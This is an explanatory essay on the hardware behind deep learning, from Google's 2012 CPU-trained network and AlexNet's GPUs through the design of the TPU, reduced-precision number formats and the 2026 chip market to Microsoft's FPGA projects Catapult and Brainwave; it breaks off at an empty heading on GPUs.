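Le and colleagues at Google used CPUs to train a nine-layer network with a billion parameters. Training ran for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores. Each copy of the network was spread across 169 machines, and five copies worked on different parts of the data. The training images were unlabelled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The team then looked for individual units that responded to particular objects. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to human bodies and cat faces.

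In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment on three servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. (Hooker's essay on hardware, discussed below, understates the equipment as two CPU cores and four GPUs.) Their network had 1.8 billion parameters and trained in a couple of days. Its best face unit reached 88.2% accuracy. Andrew Ng, who co-authored the 2009 Stanford GPU experiments, worked on both the original experiment and this one.

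Comparing Google's 1,000 machines with Stanford's three is a poor measure of GPUs against CPUs. The two neural networks differed in size and design, and they were tested on different images. The Stanford team also trained its layers one after another, while Google trained them all together. More importantly, if the CPU cluster's cores were about as fast as those of a Core i7-960, their combined peak arithmetic speed was more than 30 times that of the twelve GPUs. Much of that capacity must have gone to waste, because spreading one neural network over hundreds of machines leaves them waiting for one another. The Stanford group had far fewer machines to coordinate and bought fast network links to connect them.

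The replication does show how much cheaper it had become to do this kind of research. Coates and colleagues thought that Google's resources were beyond the reach of most deep learning researchers, but a university department could assemble three servers full of gaming graphics cards.

The same paper contains a warning against treating compute as the whole explanation. With 16 servers, the team trained a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days, and it did worse:

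| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion parameters | 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Tuning improved the larger network's results slightly, but the team acknowledged that it had not found an algorithm and design that made good use of the extra size.

Google's own results support the same conclusion. When Le and colleagues added labels and tested their network on ImageNet's full range of about 20,000 categories, it classified 15.8% of images correctly, well above the previous record. AlexNet's designers tested a version of their network on an older release with 10,184 categories, and it classified 32.6% correctly. The figures are not directly comparable, because fewer categories make an easier test, but the thousand machines had no obvious advantage over two GPUs with a better method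 and labelled data.

### Data, algorithms and software

AlexNet's creators did not give their graphics cards the main credit. In an epilogue to the paper's 2017 reprint, they praised the pioneers of convolutional networks and called ImageNet's labelled data "the essential missing ingredient". Earlier collections of labelled images had mostly held tens of thousands of pictures. For ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford gathered millions from the web and paid online workers to label them.

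The timing suggests that a large labelled dataset was necessary but not enough. Every entrant in the contest had about 1.2 million labelled images from 2010 onwards. The best program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, and the best published result on the same test before AlexNet was 25.7%. AlexNet scored 17.0%. In 2011 the Swiss group had GPUs and deep convolutional networks but only small datasets, and it won contests without changing the field. Nobody reported training a large convolutional network on ImageNet with CPUs in those years, so this history does not show the effect of the chips separately from the effect of the network.

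Even 1.2 million images were too few for a network with 60 million parameters, and without countermeasures it memorised its training data. One countermeasure was to train on random crops and mirror images, which the CPU prepared while the GPUs processed the previous batch. Another was dropout, a recent invention of Hinton's group. For each training image, dropout switches off a random half of the units in two of the large layers, so that no unit can depend on particular others. This roughly doubled the number of training steps. Dropout was a new algorithm, but it used extra compute to get more out of limited data, and cheap compute made it more practical.

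The choice of ReLU sped up training. Most earlier networks used tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, so the gradient almost vanishes and learning slows. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLU reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. If that ratio had held for AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken about a month on the two GPUs, compared with seven weeks for the well-programmed CPU using ReLU. By this rough measure, a one-line change to the network gave more than half the speedup of the change of chip. The ratio varies between networks, though, and nobody trained a full AlexNet with tanh to check. The team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older functions.

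Shared software explains what happened after the contest better than it explains the victory. Krizhevsky published his code. On his home page, he describes a later version, for cards like the GTX 580, as able to handle almost any loop-free arrangement of layers. A researcher with a similar gaming card could start from a working program instead of writing one.

After AlexNet, the computer vision community switched to deep networks over "the next year or two", according to the epilogue. Hsu writes that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and that almost all of them did afterwards. Neither account counts GPUs, but their use will have spread largely alongside neural networks, because Krizhevsky's code was written for Nvidia cards. By 2015, better hardware, more layers and many technical improvements had cut the error rate by another factor of three.

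### The hardware lottery

If neural networks needed a chip designed for video games, their success may owe something to luck. Hooker (2020) generalised this argument in *The Hardware Lottery*. In her definition, a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but most of the field took about three more decades to accept them. She mainly blames the hardware. CPUs were poorly suited to matrix multiplication, and their rapid improvement discouraged investment in specialised chips. Some groups built special machines for AI anyway. Several of these suited programs that manipulate logical statements, and the chips for neural networks did not last because they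 had no mass market to pay for new versions, as GPUs did in gaming.

She makes a similar case about software. LISP and Prolog, the favourite languages of AI researchers until the mid-1990s, handled logical rules well and neural networks badly, which helped the rule-based approach stay dominant. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) found a later example in interviews with natural language processing researchers. They recalled writing their own code for each project, and said the field had since settled on a few shared frameworks and on methods that were easy to implement in them.

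There is some direct evidence that GPUs favoured neural networks over their rivals. In 2005, a group looking for machine-learning methods to run on graphics chips found neural networks suitable but rejected support vector machines (then a leading alternative), decision trees and several other methods because these fetched too much data from memory. Support vector machines could still run on GPUs, however, and another group published a program for this in 2008.

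The general progress of chips explains much more of the delay before 2012 than the choice between types of chip. In 1990, every affordable chip was slow. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew between 100-fold and 1,000-fold per decade. Even the lower rate gives a factor of 10,000 over two decades, whereas AlexNet's two GPUs were about ten times as fast as a good CPU. Hooker overstates the limits of CPUs when she writes that training on them used up the memory bandwidth, so that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers. A CPU can multiply matrices at over 90% of its peak speed when examples are processed in batches, and Google trained a nine-layer network on CPUs.

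The word "lottery" also suggests that researchers had no influence on the outcome. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they can direct the design of hardware as well as follow it, and that the dominant approach in a field shapes the tools its members build. The years before 2012 partly support this. Nobody designed the GTX 580 for neural networks, but several groups had deliberately tried graphics cards since 2004, and some chose or changed their algorithms to suit them. As a small example, Krizhevsky split his network into two halves because of the hardware.

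Cheaper data and the choice of benchmark may also help explain the breakthrough. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) accepts that deep learning won a hardware lottery but also stresses that the internet had made images and labels much cheaper. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of test can make one method look better than another. That fits the events of 2011 and 2012 rather well, since similar networks on similar GPUs won contests in both years, but only ImageNet was large enough to persuade the rest of the field.

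Hooker's definition requires that the winning idea was not better than its rivals, which is the hardest part to establish. She concedes that it is difficult to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. In 2012 the runner-up's methods ran on CPUs, which suited them, and nobody gave them as much compute as AlexNet had to see whether they would improve. Neural networks did improve with size and training time, but that advantage only matters when compute is cheap.

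Her argument is stronger as a warning about the future. By the figures she cites, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers optimise for methods that already have customers. One of her examples is the capsule network, an alternative design for vision, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), common hardware speeds up progress by concentrating effort on what already runs well, as it did after AlexNet, but could also keep researchers on transformers when another design might be better in the long run.

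### When, and for whom

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) examined 123 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with "no noticeable discontinuities" in between. Their results hardly changed when they dated the transition to 2012 instead. If the move to GPUs had only lowered the cost of computing once, the compute used to train leading models should have jumped and then grown at its old rate.

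This does not rule out a jump. At the new rate, compute grows tenfold in about 19 months, and only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, so a single tenfold step would be hard to see. But the first switch to GPUs can't by itself explain the steeper slope, because replacing a CPU with a graphics card gives a one-time gain. To sustain the new rate, developers had to keep buying better chips, using more of them, or training for longer.

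The best-supported claim about AlexNet is that GPUs determined when the breakthrough came and who could make it. GPUs were ten times faster than CPUs for this work. CPUs took five and a half years to improve that much when they were improving fastest, and would have needed eleven years at the later rate of 23% a year. Matrix multiplication gains more from extra cores than most programs do, so the delay without GPUs might have been nearer five and a half years for a student with one computer.

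A large company would not have had to wait. If Google's 16,000 cores had run at even 1% of the speed that Intel's engineers reached, they could have trained AlexNet in about 33 hours.

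## Why did Google build the TPU, and where does the speed of AI chips come from?

Google had enough CPUs to train a large network, but not to run one for all its users. Since 2006 its engineers had discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips in its data centres, but had decided against it because the few programs that would benefit could use spare CPUs almost for free. In 2013 they projected that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech.

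According to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google responded by buying ordinary GPUs for training and starting an urgent project to design its own chip for inference. The goal was ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The team designed, tested, built and deployed the chip, called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months, and it was running in Google's data centres by 2015.

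Inference was the more pressing problem because its cost grows with every query. It was also easier to build a chip for, since it has no backward pass and can use less precise arithmetic. To save more time, the team put the TPU on a card that plugs into an existing server, let the server's CPU send the instructions, and left out many energy-saving features. On one test network, the chip drew 88% as much power at 10% load as at full load.

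### Inside the first TPU

The main part of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 cells. Each cell holds one weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running sum. The weights and inputs are 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, so software first has to round a trained network's numbers to this scale, a step called quantisation. If 127 stands for a weight of 1, for example, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38, and the rounding error is less than 0.001. Errors of this size usually do little harm in inference. In return, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

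Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. The TPU therefore reads each input once and passes it from cell to cell. This design is called a systolic array, after the regular pumping of the heart.

A 2 × 2 grid can show how it works. In a layer with two inputs, the first output might be 1 × the first input plus 2 × the second, and the second output 3 × the first input minus 1 × the second. The top row of the grid holds the first input's weights, 1 and 3, and the bottom row the second input's, 2 and −1. In each clock cycle, inputs move one cell to the right and sums move one cell down. The bottom row starts one cycle late so that each input arrives with the right sum. The table follows two examples, (2, 1) and then (0, 4), through the grid.

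| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 2) | Bottom right (weight −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×2 = 2 | | | |
| 2 | 1×0 = 0 | 3×2 = 6 | 2 + 2×1 = 4 | |
| 3 | | 3×0 = 0 | 0 + 2×4 = 8 | 6 − 1×1 = 5 |
| 4 | | | | 0 − 1×4 = −4 |

The finished outputs leave from the bottom row. They are 4 and 5 for the first example and 8 and −4 for the second. This small grid read each input once and used it twice. The TPU's grid uses each input 256 times, and with a long batch every cell is busy in nearly every cycle.

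A cell like this needs very little besides its multiplier. Lu (2017), in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law*, compares it with a GPU core and concludes that a systolic array fits more multipliers into the same area. The TPU had about 25 times as many as Nvidia's K80, a GPU of the time, on a smaller chip. Engineers had known about systolic arrays since around 1980, but Lu calls the TPU their first commercial success. He also thinks the design scales badly, because data has to stop at every cell on its way across the grid, even though a signal could cross hundreds of cells in one clock cycle.

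Most of the remaining area supplies the grid with data. Data buffers occupy 37% of the chip, arithmetic 30%, and external connections 10%. The on-chip memory holds 28 MB, enough to store the results of one layer until the next layer needs them. Control occupies 2%. The TPU has no caches and does not predict branches or switch between threads. It has about a dozen instructions, and a single instruction can keep part of the chip busy for thousands of cycles.

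### A peak of 92 trillion

The chip's peak speed follows from the size of the grid. There are 65,536 cells, each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and the clock runs at 700 MHz:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

The weights, however, come from a separate memory that delivers only 34 GB/s. One of Google's networks ran in batches of 200 examples, so the chip used each one-byte weight for 200 multiplications and 200 additions. By the roofline rule, memory limits this network to 400 × 34 billion = 13.6 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the peak. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion. To reach the peak, the network would have needed batches of about 1,350.

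"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" covers six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's work. It counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation in its figures for operations per weight byte, but as two in its figures for speed.

| Network | Multiply-adds per weight byte | Measured speed (trillion operations/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 0 | 200 | 12.3 | 13% |
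| Fully connected 1 | 168 | 9.7 | 11% |
| Recurrent 0 | 64 | 3.7 | 4% |
| Recurrent 1 | 96 | 2.8 | 3% |
| Convolutional 0 | 2,888 | 86.0 | 93% |
| Convolutional 1 | 1,750 | 14.1 | 15% |

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, were then the usual choice for language. Recurrent and fully connected networks made up 90% of the work, and memory limited the speed of all four in the table. Only the first convolutional network came close to the peak speed. The second had enough operations per byte on average, but some of its layers were too small to fill the grid, and its four fully connected layers had to wait for weights.

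A larger grid would have made the TPU slightly slower. For example, one recurrent network uses matrices of 600 × 600 weights. A 256 × 256 grid covers such a matrix in nine pieces, which take 18 microseconds in total. A 512 × 512 grid needs only four pieces, but each takes four times as long, so the total rises to 32 microseconds. The team estimated that faster memory, of the type used in the K80, would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, and that the chip might have had this memory if the project had lasted longer than 15 months.

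### Fifteen times faster than a GPU?

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the K80's two chips. Because users were waiting for the answers, the software had to meet strict deadlines. For the first fully connected network, 99% of requests had to finish within 7 milliseconds. That ruled out large batches on the CPU and GPU:

| Chip | Batch that roughly met the limit | Inferences per second | Inferences per second without the limit |
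|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 | 5,482 | 13,194 |
| GPU | 16 | 13,461 | 36,465 |
| TPU | 200 | 225,000 | 280,000 |

On this network the TPU was 17 times as fast as the GPU. The deadline slowed the GPU more than the TPU, and without it the TPU would have been about 8 times as fast.

Averaged over the six networks, weighted by their use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Its speedup over the CPU ranged from 71 times on one convolutional network to 1.2 times on the second recurrent network, where it was no faster than the GPU.

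The TPU's best-known efficiency figure, 30 to 80 times as much work per watt as the CPU and GPU, excludes the power drawn by the server that holds the card. With the server included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

Google's choice of GPU was open to obvious objections. The K80 used a design from 2012, and Google ran it without boost mode, which raises the clock speed from 560 to as much as 875 MHz. Google replied that the comparison had to use chips it could have deployed in 2015, and that Nvidia's next design lacked error protection for its on-chip memory. The extra heat from boost mode would have forced Google to put fewer cards in each server. In a test on one network, boost mode made the K80 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times as much power, so work per watt hardly changed.

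That answer is good on efficiency but weaker on speed. The test used the one network on which the K80 already matched the TPU, so the GPU would have been faster there with boost mode. If boost mode sped up every network by the same factor, the TPU's average lead would fall from 15 times to 11 times.

The CPU was also at a disadvantage because it mostly ran floating-point code, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Google converted only one network to 8-bit integers for the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times faster than before. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's performance per watt, excluding the host server's power, would have been 12–24 times the CPU's instead of 41–83 times.

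By the time the paper appeared, Nvidia was selling the P40, with a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. The TPU's rated power was 75 watts, so its peak speed per watt was still about 6.5 times as high as the P40's. Google argued that a comparison with newer GPUs should also allow for a TPU with better memory, but nobody had built that TPU. All but one of the paper's 75 or so authors had worked on the chip. Even so, they published enough detail for readers to make these corrections, and the TPU still has a clear lead over the hardware of 2015 after all of them.

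### Chips for training

The first TPU could not have trained networks well, because its 8-bit integers were too coarse for the tiny changes that training makes to each weight. If the weights run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so a correction of 0.0001 disappears when the chip rounds the result. An earlier project, whose custom chips trained speech-recognition networks from 1995, had the same problem even with 16-bit integers. Its developers had to combine two integers for each number, which doubled the training time.

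Training therefore uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. Some of the bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number, and others hold a fraction, which sets its precision. Three formats matter here:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Next value after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.001 |
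| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |

FP32 was the usual choice, but it uses a lot of memory and chip area. FP16 needs half the memory, but its range is too narrow for many gradients. For example, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. Google's researchers designed bfloat16, which keeps FP32's range but has less precision. A bfloat16 multiplier is also about half as large as an FP16 multiplier, because it handles 8 binary digits (the fraction plus a leading 1) instead of 11, and a multiplier's size grows with roughly the square of the number of digits.

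Seven fraction bits are too few to add up thousands of small products accurately or to record small changes to a weight. Training programs therefore multiply in 16 bits but keep the sums, and usually a master copy of the weights, in 32 bits.

In May 2017 Google announced TPU v2, which could train networks as well as run them. Each chip had two grids of 128 × 128 cells, which at 700 MHz could perform 46 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers. That was half the first TPU's peak, though the first TPU did not use floating-point numbers. The grids were smaller than the first TPU's, so fewer cells sat idle when a matrix didn't fit the grid. The memory was about 20 times as fast, which removed the first TPU's main weakness.

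Nvidia took the same approach that month with its V100 GPU, which added tensor cores, units that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers and add the result to a third matrix. Each tensor core does the required 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one clock cycle. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at up to 1.53 GHz, which gives it a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Its predecessor, the P100, had a peak of 21 trillion. To keep small gradients from being rounded to zero in FP16, programmers multiplied the error by a large constant before the backward pass and divided the gradients by it afterwards. Nvidia's later chips also support bfloat16.

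A GPU with tensor cores contains a lot of circuitry that is useful for little except matrix multiplication, but it still runs ordinary programs. Existing CUDA software kept working, and developers could get much of the benefit of a specialised chip without changing suppliers.

### A thousandfold in ten years

Nvidia's fastest GPU of 2012, the K20X, peaked at 3.94 trillion operations per second, while the H100 of 2022 reaches 4,000 trillion. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) breaks this gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

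| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | not counted | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The largest factor is the use of shorter numbers. The K20X's figure is for 32-bit numbers, the H100's for 8-bit numbers and the B200's for 4-bit numbers. In the energy figures Dally uses, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the same operations on 8-bit integers take 0.23 picojoules.

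Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. According to Dally, a GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its data, however much arithmetic the instruction does. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic (picojoules) | Share of energy spent on overhead | Total energy per operation (picojoules) |
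|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four products, summed | 8 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Tensor-core matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 21% | 1.1 |

The tensor core cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 14, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. CPUs have far more overhead. In one of Dally's examples, a CPU uses 250 picojoules on an instruction to add two 16-bit integers, of which the addition itself takes 0.03 picojoules.

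Dally credits manufacturing, which moved from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre production, with a factor of only 2.5. This probably understates the role of Moore's law. The K20X has about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Smaller number formats mean that each multiplier needs fewer transistors, but a chip still needs enough transistors to hold thousands of extra multipliers. Dividing up the gain differently could give manufacturing much more of the credit. Under Epoch AI's rule that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, for example, number formats would account for a factor of 4 instead of 16, leaving the rest to other causes.

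Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Recent Nvidia chips can do this when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles their peak speed. Developers first have to prune their networks to fit this pattern. Without pruning, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations per second.

The later fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200 comes partly from using shorter numbers. With 8-bit numbers on both, the B200 reaches 10,000 trillion operations per second, 2.5 times as many as the H100. The B200 also consists of two chips joined together, each about as large as a factory can make, so each is only about 1.25 times as fast as an H100. Speed rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years, but Dally puts the rise in speed per watt at 1,250-fold, so the new chip draws about four times as much power as the one from 12 years earlier.

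Shorter number formats cannot provide another gain like this. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. But Dally expected a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from a combination of better sparsity, number formats and data movement.

### Peak speed and useful speed

The first TPU ran most of its work at less than 15% of its peak speed, and peak speed is no better a guide to how fast newer chips run in practice. Analysts use it because it is available for every chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers and without sparsity. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI calls this measure an imperfect proxy, since real performance can differ from the specifications.

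Memory matters more than arithmetic for AI agents, which work through long tasks and long texts, because the chip has to read the stored data of all the previous tokens to produce each new one. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a study for Epoch AI, Li estimated how many agent requests the world's AI chips could serve at once. This capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

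The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) bases the estimate on a model in which each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 more. In this model, Nvidia's GB300 serves eight times as many requests as the H200, an H100 with more memory, although the GB300's lead in peak speed is far smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, makes up 50% of the world's peak capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents. The model is optimistic, at least for some networks. When Epoch AI checked it against an actual network, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

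Manufacturers' own comparisons vary even more. Nvidia reported that a GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as an H200 system. That figure is a best case for one AI model and one set of response-time requirements, and it combines gains from the chip, new software and the close linking of 72 GPUs.

### GPUs and TPUs in late 2026

Google has increased its chips' memory bandwidth more than their arithmetic speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, TPU v7, also called Ironwood, does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 7.37 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is 50 times the arithmetic speed of the first TPU and more than 200 times its memory bandwidth.

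In 2026 Google released two TPUs together, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. A group of 9,600 8t chips has a peak speed of 121 exaflops (121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) with 4-bit numbers, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's $250B AI Chip Opportunity Takes Aim At NVDA*, or about 12,600 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that two more versions are due in 2027. The 8tx, for confidential data, and the 8i Max, for very long texts, are both new arrangements of existing chips.

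Nvidia's newest generation is Vera Rubin. Nvidia (2026) said in November that Vera Rubin had the best results in a new industry benchmark for agents. Nvidia gives its peak speed as 50,000 trillion FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Using a model, Epoch AI estimates that Vera Rubin has about 2.2 times the agent capacity of the GB300 per GPU, a much smaller gain than the eightfold step before it.

Nvidia still leads the market, but its share depends on what one counts:

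| Measure | Nvidia | Custom chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity in use, end of 2025 | over 66% | not given |
| AI computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | 62.5% | Google alone, 25.4% |
| AI chips shipped, forecast for 2027 | 33.1% | about 60% |

Epoch AI estimated the first two rows, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports the second. The forecast is from the research firm DIGITIMES, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. DIGITIMES expects shipments to grow from 15.8 million chips in 2026 to 26 million in 2027, when custom chips would outnumber GPUs for the first time. Nvidia's share is much lower in this forecast because DIGITIMES counts an inexpensive custom chip the same as a top GPU. Computing power is a better measure of who can train or run large models, and by that measure Nvidia was still well ahead in mid-2026.

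Price is the main argument for TPUs. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* gives estimates from February 2026 of $10,500 to $15,000 for a TPU and $40,000 to $50,000 for a Blackwell GPU. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times puts the difference at only about 30%. The lower TPU prices may be what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the chips, rather than what outside customers pay. In Mint's report, a UBS analyst rates Google's Ironwood TPU as comparable to Nvidia's GB300 for inference but only about half as fast for training.

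Google's 2013 decision to build TPUs has worked well for its own computing. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google now also sells TPUs to customers including Anthropic, Meta and Apple. Jump Trading, a financial firm, has thousands of TPUs but still trains mainly on Nvidia chips. Its technology chief told Bloomberg that TPUs work very well for some tasks. Nvidia, which long promoted its GPUs for every AI task, has begun to sell more specialised chips for inference, using technology from the start-up Groq.

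## What part did FPGAs play?

Engineers put a neural network on an FPGA in 1992, twelve years before the first such work on graphics cards. But the networks behind the 2012 breakthrough were trained on GPUs. The best-documented success of FPGAs came several years later, when Microsoft used them to run trained networks for its search engine, Bing. Accounts of deep learning nonetheless often credit FPGAs, GPUs and TPUs alike with its rise, and surveys of AI hardware, such as Xu, Banerjee and Gupta's *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), list the three together.

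### Rewiring a chip

Much of an FPGA consists of tiny memories called look-up tables. A table with two inputs stores four bits, one for each combination of inputs. If it stores 0, 0, 0, 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If it stores 0, 1, 1, 0 instead, its output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Given the same inputs, these two tables together add two one-bit numbers. The first produces the carry and the second produces the sum. Real tables have more inputs, and programmable switches connect them into larger circuits. Modern FPGAs also contain ready-made multipliers and blocks of memory.

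An engineer describes the circuit in a special language, and a compiler works out the contents of every table and the setting of every switch. Compiling can take hours, but loading the result onto the chip takes only seconds (Putnam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2016, *A Reconfigurable Fabric for Accelerating Large-Scale Datacenter Services*).

Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, measured the drawbacks of this flexibility by implementing the same test circuits on an FPGA and as an ASIC, both made with a 90-nanometre process.

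| | FPGA compared with ASIC |
|---|---|
| Area, look-up tables only | 35 times |
| Area, with ready-made multipliers and memories | 18 times |
| Area, with very heavy use of them (estimate) | under 5 times |
| Delay | 3 to 4 times |
| Power for switching | 14 times |

Neural networks are mostly multiplications, so they should be nearer the lower end of the range for area. The ready-made blocks improved speed less than area. The FPGA that Microsoft tested in 2018 ran at 250 to 300 MHz, while Nvidia's V100 GPU ran at up to 1,530 MHz.

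### Catapult

Microsoft's first large experiment, Catapult, put an FPGA in each of 1,632 servers and linked the chips directly to one another. Putnam and colleagues translated more than 30,000 lines of Bing's ranking software into circuits by hand. A chain of seven FPGAs scored each web page against a query. On the first chip, 43 different circuits read the page simultaneously and calculated nearly 4,500 features, such as how often each search term appeared.

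A GPU is built to apply one instruction to many pieces of data. It could have handled Bing's ranking by processing pages in large batches, but users would have had to wait for each batch to fill. GPUs also needed too much power for the free slot in Microsoft's servers, which could power and cool a card of at most 25 watts.

With the FPGAs, each ranking server handled 95% more work within the same time limit. The cards and their network added less than 30% to the total cost of a server, so Bing got at least 50% more ranking per dollar. This is good evidence that FPGAs were useful in data centres, but weak evidence about their role in deep learning. The features were hand-written rules. The last stage used a machine-learned scoring model, but Putnam and colleagues do not describe it as a neural network.

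### Brainwave

Microsoft began running deep learning on these FPGAs with Project Brainwave, which Burger (2017) announced in *Microsoft unveils Project Brainwave for real-time AI*. Its engineers designed a processor for neural networks and loaded it onto the FPGA, instead of designing a separate circuit for each network. Programmers could then change the network by changing a short program, without hours of compiling.

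Bing relied on recurrent networks. For a single request, such a network uses each weight only once per step of the text, so an ordinary chip spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from external memory. Brainwave loaded the weights once and left them in small memories spread across the FPGA, next to the multipliers. Intel's Stratix 10 FPGA has 11,721 of these memories, and each can deliver 40 bits per clock cycle. At 600 MHz, that makes

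11,721 × 5 bytes × 600 million = 35 TB/s

which is about a thousand times as fast as the external memory that supplied weights to Google's first TPU. The drawback is capacity. All the memories together hold only 30 MB.

The team designed its own number formats to fit more weights into this space. In the shortest format, a group of numbers shares one exponent, which sets their scale. Each number keeps only a sign and a two-bit fraction, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 times the scale, positive or negative. With a scale of 0.25, the weights 0.7, 0.3, −0.45 and 0.05 become 0.75, 0.25, −0.5 and 0.

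This rounding is very coarse, but Chung, Fowers and colleagues found in *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* that a similar format with three-bit fractions reduced the accuracy of three of Microsoft's networks by only 1% to 3%. One to three more passes through the training data made up the loss. In a later version of the design, the FPGA had room for about 49 million weights, in 306 blocks of 400 × 400. At three bits each, they take up 18 MB. 8-bit weights would have needed 49 MB and would not have fitted. Microsoft could split larger networks across several FPGAs.

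An early Stratix 10 had 80,000 multiply-and-add units running at 300 MHz, for a peak of 48 trillion operations per second. On a large recurrent network, it reached 39.5 trillion, or 82% of the peak, with a batch size of one. The first TPU had reached 3% or 4% of its peak on Google's recurrent networks, even with batches. However, the Stratix 10's operations were much simpler than a GPU's because its numbers had so few bits.

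Bing used Brainwave for two networks that find passages to answer a query. On CPUs, the first, TP1, had handled 95% of requests within 9 milliseconds. A version more than ten times as large took 0.85 milliseconds on FPGAs. Engineers had removed the recurrent layers from the second, DeepScan, to make it fast enough for CPUs, but it still took 15 milliseconds. With those layers restored, it took 5 milliseconds on FPGAs. Bing therefore got better networks as well as faster answers. By 2018 Brainwave was running on tens of thousands of machines.

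### Single requests on a GPU

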